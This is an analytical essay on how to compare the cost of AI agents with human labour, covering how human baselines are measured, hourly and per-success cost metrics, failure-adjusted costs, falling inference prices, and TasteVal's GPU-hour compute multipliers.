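*v*<sub>H</sub> = (*w* · *h* + *e*) / *p* + *P* / *n*

Here *w* is the cost of an hour, *h* is the average number of hours per attempt, *e* is spending on tools and computing per attempt, and *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. *P* is the cost of preparation, spread over *n* tasks. Many comparisons use only *w* · *h*, and researchers choose *w* and *h* in very different ways.

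### Contractors and maintainers

The number of hours depends heavily on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of METR's code on four problems that both groups worked on, and maintainers scored the solutions. A score of 1 meant the solution could go into the code as it was, 0.75 that it could go in despite small flaws, and 0.25 that it needed minor changes first.

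| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting step that failed | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| A change to a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Half of a two-part request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 1 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The maintainers needed 35 minutes for all four problems, and the contractors needed almost six hours, about ten times as long. At $150 an hour, the maintainers' work would cost $87.50 and the contractors' $890. The contractors would have had to charge less than $15 an hour to match the maintainers' cost. Two of the contractors' four solutions were also imperfect.

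Four problems from one repository are too few to establish a general ratio, but the reason for the gap applies widely. The maintainers already knew the code, while the contractors often had to learn about its tools and techniques first. The 35 minutes do not include the months in which the maintainers gained that knowledge. The maintainers' time is the right comparison for a company that employs them, because it has already paid for that knowledge, but a company that would have to hire someone new should use a time closer to the contractors'.

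Checking an agent's work also takes longer for someone who doesn't know the code. Contractors took an average of 8 minutes to score a solution, while maintainers took 3.5 minutes and agreed with one another much more closely.

Some of the measured time goes to dealing with the test itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. An employee who receives a familiar kind of request wouldn't need most of that time.

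### Which attempts count

In the earlier example, two programmers speed up a slow program, one in two hours and the other in eight. Suppose two others try but give up, one after three hours and the other after seven.

| What the evaluator counts | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest success | 2 | $300 |
| Geometric mean of the successes | 4 | $600 |
| Ordinary mean of the successes | 5 | $750 |
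| All hours worked, per success | 10 | $1,500 |

An agent that costs $500 per success is more expensive than the person if we use the first row, but costs a third as much as the person if we use the last. If the agent's cost includes its failures, the fair comparison is with the last row.

Researchers often leave failed attempts out of the cost of human work. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the time horizons of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, collected 733 human attempts, of which 495 were correct. It used only the correct attempts to estimate how long each problem takes. If the failed attempts took as long on average as the correct ones, counting them would raise the human cost per correct answer by 48%.

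In the METR study, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so the same calculation would nearly double the cost. That probably overstates the cost to a typical employer, who could avoid some of the failures that Kwa and colleagues attribute to a lack of expertise or to their payment scheme. They kept only successful attempts partly because these failures are poor evidence of how hard a task is for a model.

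They acknowledge that this choice makes tasks look shorter than they are. People who would have taken the longest tend to give up or run out of time, so the average leaves out their times, just as a token cap excludes an agent's most expensive solutions. The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of human attempts succeed.

Counting only the best attempt makes the human baseline stronger but can understate its cost. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's average over six runs with the best expert attempt on each task. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three per task, at a mean cost of $9,123 per expert run. An employer who doesn't know in advance which expert will do best has to pay for all three, which costs about $27,400. Claude Opus 5.5's average cost was $282, about 1/32 of the cost of one expert run and 1/97 of the cost of three.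 If the employer already knows who the best researcher is, it could pay for that person alone, though probably at a higher wage.

### How researchers obtain the hours

A timed attempt is the most direct evidence of how long a task takes a person, but its usefulness depends on the participants' incentives. METR's bonuses for speed encourage people to work faster than they would in an ordinary job. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological capabilities relevant to biosecurity, participants reported their own times. They were asked for truthful estimates and told that the time wouldn't affect their pay. Participants hired through the freelance platform Upwork also had to turn on a time tracker that captured their screens.

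The cost of human work should also include the time needed to make it good enough to use. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, a senior expert checked each person's finished document. If it fell short, the person had to revise it, and the extra time counted towards the total. The hours can therefore be compared with an agent's cost that includes repairs.

Some researchers estimate human time after the work is done. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which agents research topics and present the results in Google documents, has no controlled human baseline. It estimates an average of three hours per task from the edit history of documents that people made while building the benchmark. The history records edits at intervals of about three minutes, so it can miss reading and planning before the first edit, and a long gap could be either thinking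 or a break.

Experts can also estimate how long a task should take, but their errors don't all go in one direction. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, experts who hadn't worked on the tasks carried out 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, while the earlier estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours, which is 24% too high. The paper reports an overestimate of 33% because it compares the measured time with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours.

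By contrast, Kwa and colleagues found that the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, understated how long contractors needed, especially on the easiest problems. This made older models' horizons look too short and recent progress look too fast. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on these tasks, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. The researchers think the underestimates may explain some of the difference.

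METR also estimates the human time for many of its longest tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), only 5 of the 31 METR tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times. In HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, 110 of 189 tasks have at least one successful human attempt. The longest tasks matter most for the strongest agents, so those agents' horizons depend largely on estimated human times.

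### The effort behind the NanoGPT records

METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun shows that human effort is difficult to reconstruct after the fact. The two contributors METR interviewed estimated how long they had spent on six of their records.

| Record | Reduction in training time | Estimated hours | Contributor's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 20–35 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 12–24 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 3–8 |
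| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 30–60 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 20–40 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 20–40 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 105–207 |

This is about 14 hours per 1% improvement, or between 11 and 21 hours if every estimate were at the low or high end of its range. Hours and improvement are only weakly related for individual records. For example, record 38 took three times as long as record 43 and produced less than a quarter of the improvement.

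Contributors spent much of their time on ideas that failed. The contributor of record 34 spent about 20 of the 25 hours exploring before finding the idea that worked. Record 58 took about three days and some 30 ideas, most of which failed. The human cost should include this time, just as the agents' cost should include their failed experiments.

To cover the other records, METR asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each one from the code changes and the discussion around them. METR warned the model that finished code doesn't show the failed attempts that came before it. The model still estimated a total of about 90 hours for the six records whose contributors had reported 142. For record 46, it estimated about 7 hours for a small code change that had taken the contributor 40 hours of reading and experiments.

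METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 142/90, or 1.58. This raises the model's average from 10 hours per 1% to about 16, in line with METR's price of $2,500. For all 82 records, the corrected total is about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

The factor is very uncertain because it is based on only six records. METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.07 to 2.62, or $1,600 to $3,900 per 1% improvement. The interval also doesn't cover any difference between the two people interviewed and the other contributors. The two were among the most prolific contributors, and less experienced people may have needed longer to set a similar record.

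The estimate leaves out some human effort. One contributor reported about 500 hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over the year, which he didn't assign to any particular record. Divided among his 18 records, that would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the table. The 500-hour figure is uncertain, since METR elsewhere describes this time as only several days. The estimate also omits the time of researchers whose published ideas inspired three of the six records, and of anyone who worked on the speedrun without setting a record.

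Each of these omissions makes human progress look cheaper than it was, and METR agrees that it has probably underestimated the effort. The size of the correction depends on which hours a company would have to pay for. The company could use published research for free, but it would have to pay its own researchers for the time they spend thinking.

### The price of an hour

Once the evaluator has the hours, the choice of wage can change the cost by as much again.

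| Source | Price per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hard Part Comes After Search* | $15 | Assumed pay for annotators |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | About $54 on average | Median wage in each occupation |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | $119 | Average salary of the experts |
| Kwa and colleagues | $143.61 | Average salary of a mid-level Google engineer |
| METR's NanoGPT study | $150 | Salary of $300,000 for a junior AI researcher |

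Part of this range is reasonable, because AI researchers earn more than most office workers. METR recommends using the market wage of the people who would ordinarily do the work. The hours and the wage then describe the same kind of worker, which isn't always the case. GDPval and *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, both multiply the hours of experienced professionals by the median wage for their occupation. An experienced professional probably works faster and earns more than the median worker, so this method can understate the cost of either one. Multiplying a slow contractor's hours by a maintainer's high wage would overstate the cost.

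An employer also pays more than the salary. A salary of $300,000 for 2,000 hours is $150 an hour. But if taxes, benefits and equipment add 25%, and holidays, meetings and training leave 1,500 hours for the work itself, the employer pays $375,000 for those hours, or $250 an hour. A contractor's fee normally covers such costs, but a platform may add its own charge. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* puts the cost of human attempts at its 110 tasks at $4,950 before any platform fees. The human figure should include these costs because the price of a token already covers the provider's buildings, staff and idle hardware.

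TasteVal shows how much the assumed wage can change the cost of human work. The experts worked a median of 67 hours, which costs about $8,000 at $119 an hour. The other $1,100 or so of the average run's cost covers GPU time and the AI agent that wrote their code. At $150 an hour, the same run would cost about $11,200, or 40 times as much as a run by Opus 5.5. At $54, it would cost about $4,800, or 17 times as much. These figures are approximate because they combine median hours with an average cost, but Opus 5.5 is far cheaper at either wage.

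The wage matters much less when people do most of the work on both sides of the comparison. In GDPval, doubling every wage would double the cost of the professional working alone, but also the cost of reviewing and redoing GPT-5's work, so trying GPT-5 first would still be 1.18 times cheaper. The ratio of the professional's cost to GPT-5's, which leaves out the review, would double from 474 to about 950.

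### Training and preparation

The wage covers general education, but preparation for a particular task should be counted separately. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each TasteVal expert to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At $119 an hour, that time is worth $476 to $1,904, or up to a fifth of the average cost of a run.

The share of preparation to charge to one task depends on how often the person will use it. One of the NanoGPT contributors spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning how the code and the submission process worked, and about 10 minutes on his last. Even the full 70 hours comes to only about four hours per record when divided among his 18 records. If he had planned to make a single contribution, the whole $10,500 for those hours would be charged to it. Evaluators should treat the cost of setting up an agent in the same way, so that they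 don't charge one side's preparation all at once while spreading the other's over years.

### Whether the person may use AI

Human baselines that ban AI tools show how an AI system compares with unaided people, but an employer usually needs to know whether the system can replace a worker who already has those tools, which requires a baseline that allows them. METR barred AI tools for its HCAST baselines but allowed them for RE-Bench, where Kwa and colleagues note that they may have raised the human scores. Their time horizon combines both kinds of baseline.

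It isn't always clear what counts as human work. The TasteVal experts had to design and interpret their experiments without AI, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. That suits a test of experimental judgement, but it means the $9,123 is the price of an expert using AI to write and run code, not of an expert working alone.

A ban on AI tools is becoming harder to enforce, which is one reason *ABC-Bench* recorded participants' screens. A ban may also make people slower than they would have been a few years ago, if they have come to depend on AI for parts of their work. People working without AI could then take longer in 2026 than in 2022 on the same tasks.

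Zeinali and colleagues use two sets of expert results for the same tasks, one with AI and one without. The hours with AI include writing prompts, waiting for answers and correcting them, and are on average about 23% lower than the hours without AI. A cost comparison that uses the hours with AI also has to add the price of the expert's AI tools.

### Reporting a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, lists what readers need to judge a human baseline. A report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. It should also describe the time allowed and spent, the resources available, the incentives, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

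These details let readers tell a weak baseline from a difficult task. If the participants had little reason to try hard, for example, a model could beat them without being especially capable. Developers didn't report such details consistently when the standard appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Each report included some of the recommended details, but a few were missing from all three.

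## What does AI work cost per hour of human work replaced?

An AI agent can have two very different hourly rates. Its cost per agent-hour is the price of running it for an hour. Its cost per human-equivalent hour is the price of having it complete work that would take a skilled person an hour. The agent that speeds up the slow program costs $18 per agent-hour but $1.50 per human-equivalent hour, because it does four hours of human work in 20 minutes.

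### The price of running time

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports the first kind of rate. Penetration testers look for security weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. One version of the study's agent cost $291.47, or $18.21 an hour, and another cost $944.07, or $59 an hour, so each ran for about 16 hours. At 40 hours a week, these rates come to $37,876 and $122,720 a year, compared with average pay of $125,034 for a US penetration tester. The paper concludes that such agents are already competitive on cost.

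That salary works out at about $60 an hour, roughly what the more expensive agent costs per hour of running time. To convert the agent's rate into a cost per human-equivalent hour, an evaluator needs to know how long a person would take to do the same work. If the agent did in 16 hours what takes a tester 40, it would cost about $24 per human-equivalent hour. If it did in that time only what takes a tester eight hours, it would cost $118.

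### Ord's reading of METR's cost chart

METR's tasks come with human times, so they allow the second kind of rate. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used them to ask whether longer time horizons come at a higher hourly cost. He defines the hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If *h*(*x*) is the horizon an agent reaches with a budget of *x* dollars per task, the hourly cost is

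*c*(*x*) = *x* / *h*(*x*)

To estimate the hourly cost, Ord used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5 that plots the horizon of several models against cost, with logarithmic scales on both axes. On this chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for cheaper rates are further to the left. METR's total spending on each model wouldn't give the hourly cost, because METR keeps its agents running until their performance has levelled off, and sometimes far beyond that.

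For each model, Ord drew the constant-cost line that just touches its curve. The point of contact, which he calls the sweet spot, is where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by less than 1%. He also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so a 1% longer horizon costs 10% more. He acknowledges that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

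| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| xAI's Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its final plateau begins |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | $13 for tasks of 45 minutes | $120 for tasks of 2 hours |

The human software engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour at best, and their cost rises roughly in proportion to the length of the task. GPT-5's cost rises much faster. By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240, or about 24 times as much, for a two-hour task.

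Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects growth in spending that can't continue, and long tasks will become affordable to run with agents well after agents can first complete them.

However, Ord advises against relying on the finding that some models cost as much as people, because he is unsure of the prices. METR had estimated the cost of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's prices, and Ord suspects that the true costs are several times lower because o1 is an older and expensive model. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Ord also had only a few models to work with and didn't plot hourly cost against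 release date.

A pricing error of this kind would weaken his comparison between models, which depends heavily on the OpenAI models whose prices are in doubt. If GPT-5 really cost a quarter as much, its two hourly rates would fall to about $3 and $30, but the two-hour tasks would still cost nine times as much per hour.

### Does a longer horizon need a higher hourly cost?

Even with correct prices, Ord's rate can overstate the cost of a task because the budget is the most an agent may spend on each task, and a typical task may use less. METR also estimates a horizon from tasks of many lengths, so a larger budget can lengthen the horizon by letting the agent finish tasks much longer than the horizon.

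Suppose an agent completes two-hour tasks for $4 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $40 each, and its estimated horizon reaches two hours only if the eight-hour successes are included. Ord's method divides $40 by two hours and gives $20 per hour of human work. But the agent's successful runs cost $2 per hour of human work on the two-hour tasks and $5 on the eight-hour tasks.

More than 80% of the successful runs that Kwa and colleagues priced cost less than about $14 per human-equivalent hour, a tenth of the human wage. A typical success is therefore unlikely to cost as much as $120 or $350 per hour.

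AISI's cybersecurity results separate the effect of a larger budget from that of a better model. Dividing the token budget by the 80% time horizon gives a version of Ord's rate in tokens per hour of human work.

| | Budget of 2.5 million tokens | Budget of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 3.8 million per human hour | 12.5 million per human hour |
| Best current models | 1.3 million per human hour | 3.6 million per human hour |

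The larger budget roughly triples the tokens used per human hour in each row, which supports Ord, but the comparison within each column goes against him because models with longer horizons need about a third as many tokens per human hour. AISI had also estimated that, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year.

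This is good evidence that horizons can grow quickly without an increase in tokens per human hour, at least in cybersecurity. It is weaker evidence about dollars, because newer models may cost more per token. Ord's finding is more convincing as a description of what happens when someone pushes one model towards its limit.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons an agent's bill can rise. The agent may be completing more work, or it may be spending more per hour of human work it replaces. An agent that spends $2 on a one-hour task and $16 on an eight-hour task spends eight times as much on the second, but its cost is $2 per hour on both.

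The essay suggests that each model's costs first grow in proportion to task length, as a person's do, and then rise faster as the model approaches its limit. A better model's costs stay proportional up to longer task lengths. The essay's charts use invented data, so they illustrate this explanation but don't test it.

Redwood Research also expects exceptions, especially on tasks where a program can easily check the answer. On those tasks, an agent might keep improving but need eight times the compute to double its horizon. Each doubling would then quadruple the cost of replacing an hour of human work.

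### Tasks that agents do cheaply or not at all

Tom Cunningham argues in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that for most tasks, an agent either costs less than a person or can't do the task at all.

If he is right, the hourly cost of completed work stays below the wage no matter how long the tasks are. Longer tasks would mainly increase the share that the agent can't complete at any price. A very high rate such as o3's $350 would then mean that the budget had grown but the agent could not solve more tasks, and few buyers would pay it.

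The note contains little data, and the claim that no amount of money would help is hard to test. Cunningham prefers a weaker claim, that the returns to spending fall faster for agents than for people. He measures this with elasticity, the percentage increase in value from spending 1% more. A firm that maximises value minus cost stops when another dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value. At that point,

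ε = *E* / *V*

Here ε is the elasticity, *E* is total spending and *V* is the total value it produces. If the elasticity is 0.2 for an agent and 0.8 for a person, and each produces $100,000 of value, the firm spends $20,000 on the agent and $80,000 on the person. The agent produces half of the value for a fifth of the spending, so a firm's low spending on agents is poor evidence that they contribute little.

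By the same formula, if value grows in proportion to the length of the task, the firm should run an agent up to Ord's saturation point, where the elasticity is 0.1, only when the work is worth ten times what the agent costs. If the agent costs $120 an hour, each hour of work would have to be worth $1,200.

### Tokens per hour of human work

AISI measured how the tokens needed for a task grow with the time it takes a person. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the researchers took the fewest tokens that any of the tested agents had used to solve it. They fitted a power law,

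*N* = *a* · *t*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *N* is the number of tokens, *t* is the human time and *a* is a constant. The exponent *b* was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Dividing both sides by *t* gives *a* · *t*<sup>*b* − 1</sup> tokens per human hour, so the hourly requirement stays constant if *b* is 1 and falls with task length if *b* is lower. At 0.7, an eight-hour task needs 4.3 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, or 46% fewer for each hour of human work.

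AISI also gives round numbers that don't fit this result well. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A thousandfold increase between a minute and an hour would require an exponent of about 1.7, and the tokens needed per hour of human work would then rise steeply with task length. The fitted range is probably the better guide because it comes from the task data, but the discrepancy is large enough to matter when extrapolating to a week of work.

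Using the cheapest success also makes long tasks look less expensive than they usually are. It leaves out tasks that no agent solved, as well as failed or wasteful runs on the others. The agents may have solved only the long tasks that happened to need few tokens. AISI notes that individual tasks vary considerably around the trend and that the pattern may differ in other fields.

Counting different runs can by itself change the hourly cost more than tenfold. Suppose an agent attempts an eight-hour task ten times, with a limit of $80 per attempt. Two attempts succeed, costing $16 and $40, and the eight failures cost an average of $48.

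| What the evaluator counts | Amount | Per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest success | $16 | $2.00 |
| Average success | $28 | $3.50 |
| Average attempt | $44 | $5.50 |
| Spending limit | $80 | $10.00 |
| All spending, per success | $220 | $27.50 |

AISI's power law corresponds to the first row, with tokens in place of dollars, and Ord's rate is closest to the fourth. A buyer who has to keep trying until the task is done pays the amount in the last row. Because the agent fails more often on longer tasks, AISI could find that tokens per hour of human work stay flat or fall while the buyer's cost per hour rises.

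### How failure raises the hourly cost

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each attempt costs $10 per hour of human work, and the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every such hour. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life by analogy with radioactive decay. Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives an hourly cost of

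*c*(*t*) = *c*<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>*t*/*H*</sup>

where *c*<sub>0</sub> is the cost of an attempt per human-equivalent hour, *t* is the length of the task and *H* is the half-life. With a half-life of two hours, the costs are as follows.

| Task length | Chance of success | Cost of one attempt | Cost per success | Per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | $10 | $14 | $14 |
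| 2 hours | 50% | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| 4 hours | 25% | $40 | $160 | $40 |
| 8 hours | 6.25% | $80 | $1,280 | $160 |

On short tasks, the agent is much cheaper than a person paid $150 an hour, but on eight-hour tasks it is slightly more expensive, even though its attempts cost the same per hour at every task length. The two cost the same on tasks of 7.8 hours. Halving the price of an attempt would raise this break-even length by one half-life, to 9.8 hours, while doubling the half-life would raise it to 15.6 hours.

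McFadyen and colleagues found that later generations of models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more often, not by using consistently fewer tokens. A newer model could therefore cost much less per success than its predecessor even if it used as many tokens per attempt.

The $1,280 figure assumes a constant failure rate. With β set to 1, the curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted also gives a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, but it gives 20% instead of 6.25% on an eight-hour task. The cost per success is then $400, or $50 an hour. The 50% horizon alone therefore doesn't determine the cost of long tasks.

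The cost also depends on how the buyer handles failures. The table's figures are for failed attempts that all run to the end. If the agent noticed each fatal mistake immediately and started again, the eight-hour task would cost about $433. If the task could be split into four two-hour pieces, with a free and reliable test after each, every piece would cost $40 and the whole task $160, or $20 an hour. Many real tasks don't divide so neatly, and a person may have to check each piece.

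The cost also depends on whether failures are random. In Cunningham's picture, an agent given 16 eight-hour tasks might always solve one and never solve the other 15. A buyer who tried each task once would still spend $1,280 for one success, but a buyer who knew in advance which task the agent could solve would pay $80, or $10 per hour of human work. METR's mixed results for its GPT-5 agent suggest that real agents are somewhere between failing at random and always failing the same tasks.

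### Falling prices for work that agents can already do

Hourly costs also change as models and prices change. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available prices, then fitted a trend while holding the score constant. Their main estimates cover models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

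| Benchmark | Times cheaper each year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

They put the decline at about five- to tenfold a year. For software, which is closest to METR's tasks, the estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price increase.

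Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring models rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that the two trends are compatible. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much.

The hourly cost of the best models can rise or fall as the bill for using them rises, so the price trend at the frontier is compatible with either answer to Ord's question. If horizons grow nearly sixfold a year, as on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a threefold increase in the bill would cut the cost per human-equivalent hour by about half, while an 18-fold increase would about triple it. These benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks, so we can't tell from this calculation which is happening.

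Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to another of Ord's essays, argues that the burden is temporary. It points out that the models in his cost analysis were all among the best when they were released, so the analysis doesn't show how cheap the same ability later became. On FrontierMath, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token.

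That example corresponds to a fivefold decline over a full year, and Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave a faster rate of 13-fold a year. The earlier essay warns that benchmarks may exaggerate such declines, because small models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in other work.

Louis Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per token fell much more slowly. He combined posted prices with a capability scale based on many benchmarks and estimated that the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. His index didn't fall in the last seven months of that period.

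Part of the difference comes from what each study prices. Zhu's index measures the price per token for models across the market, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. The other estimates track the cheapest ways to reach a given score. An employer needs the price per completed task, but Zhu's data don't show whether that rose or fell, because he had token counts from only July or August 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. The November version of his paper withdraws a per-task result he reported in August.

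If o3's work really cost $350 an hour, its price would have to fall by about two-thirds to match Ord's human rate of $120. That would take six to eight months if the price fell five- to tenfold a year, but about two years if it fell by 40% a year and the number of tokens stayed the same.

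## Can GPU-hours or energy serve as the common unit?

Dollar costs change with wages and token prices, but an hour on a particular chip and a joule of energy don't. Two benchmarks from October 2026 use these units. TasteVal gives experts and models the same number of GPU-hours for experiments, and Joules-to-GDP divides the value of an AI system's work by the energy it used.

### Equal GPU-hours for experts and models

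Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure one part of research taste, the ability to choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They keep its eight tasks secret but describe a similar one. The participant picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, aiming to make a small model predict new text as accurately as possible.

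The participant, either one of 24 experts or a model, describes each experiment in words, and the same coding agent runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results. Differences in programming skill should therefore have little effect on the scores. A monitor rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the coding agent.

A run ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40 GPU-hours, so participants can read and plan without using them up. The median model run took 48 hours of wall-clock time, and the median expert worked for 67 hours.

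The compute multiplier compares the GPU-hours that the expert and the model needed for the same score:

*m* = *x*<sub>H</sub>(*s*) / *x*<sub>A</sub>(*s*)

Here *s* is the lower of the two final scores, and *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> are the GPU-hours that the expert and the model needed to reach it. The side with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget. The performance multiplier leaves out compute and compares final scores on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert on that task scores 1.

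In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 GPU-hours. The model reaches 1 after 20 GPU-hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2, and its performance multiplier is 1.5. If the model had finished at only 1.05, its compute multiplier would still be 2, because that measure doesn't count gains made after the model catches up with the expert. To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the results to the expert scale.

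Claude Opus 5.5's average compute multiplier of 2.30 is equivalent to matching the expert's 40-GPU-hour result with about 17 GPU-hours. The confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37) is wide mainly because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. When the researchers counted only the results reached within a given budget, the average stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 to 40 GPU-hours.

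Even with equal GPU-hours, each Opus 5.5 run cost $282 and each expert run cost $9,123. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending on four of the tasks, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts at lower cost, so it had no finite expenditure horizon within those budgets.

### Two growth rates from the same runs

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before then. In the same runs, the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) since 2023, with no statistically significant change in its trend.

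The difference comes from the shape of the score curves. Multiplying a weaker model's compute multiplier by 40 roughly estimates the GPU-hours an expert needs to match that model's final score.

| Model | Performance multiplier | Compute multiplier | Expert's GPU-hours to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.92 | 0.59 | 24 |

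The experts therefore make 43% of their total improvement in about 3 GPU-hours and 92% in about 24. The last 8% takes another 16. These figures are averages over different tasks, so they only approximate an expert's progress on any one task. Even so, near the experts' final score, a small difference in results corresponds to a large difference in compute.

GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5 came out about nine months apart. Between them, the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14, a factor of 1.6, and the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30, a factor of 8.2. Compute efficiency therefore doubled about three times, while the final score completed only 70% of one doubling.

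The same flattening may explain part of the acceleration. From GPT-4 to o3, the performance multiplier nearly doubled and the compute multiplier rose less than threefold. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 24%, but the compute multiplier rose almost fourfold. Scores that grow at a steady rate can produce a compute multiplier whose growth accelerates as models approach and pass the experts. The three-month doubling time is therefore weak evidence on its own that models have started to improve faster at research.

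It can still be the more useful figure for a company short of GPUs, because it shows how much experiment time a better model would save. The performance multiplier also has a weakness, because it depends on the units of each task's score and on the choice of starting solution, and doubling a score can be much harder on one task than on another.

### Thinking more to use fewer GPU-hours

TasteVal's compute budget excludes the tokens a model uses to plan experiments and interpret the results, so a model can make better use of its GPU-hours by thinking more. With the same 40 GPU-hours, Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. It appears clearly less efficient than the experts at low effort and slightly more efficient at maximum effort.

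Jaffe and Sherburn also tried making Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six tasks, this made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at maximum effort but raised the total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the relative prices of tokens and GPU time, which a comparison in GPU-hours leaves out.

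The multiplier also depends on the feedback available. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the scores from the model on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figure probably understates how well the model would compare with experts who could not.

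### Serial and parallel GPU-hours

Twenty GPUs running for two hours and one GPU running for 40 hours both use 40 GPU-hours. If each experiment takes two hours on one GPU, both arrangements allow 20 experiments. Only the researcher with one GPU can use each result to choose the next experiment, because the 20 GPUs run all the experiments at the same time.

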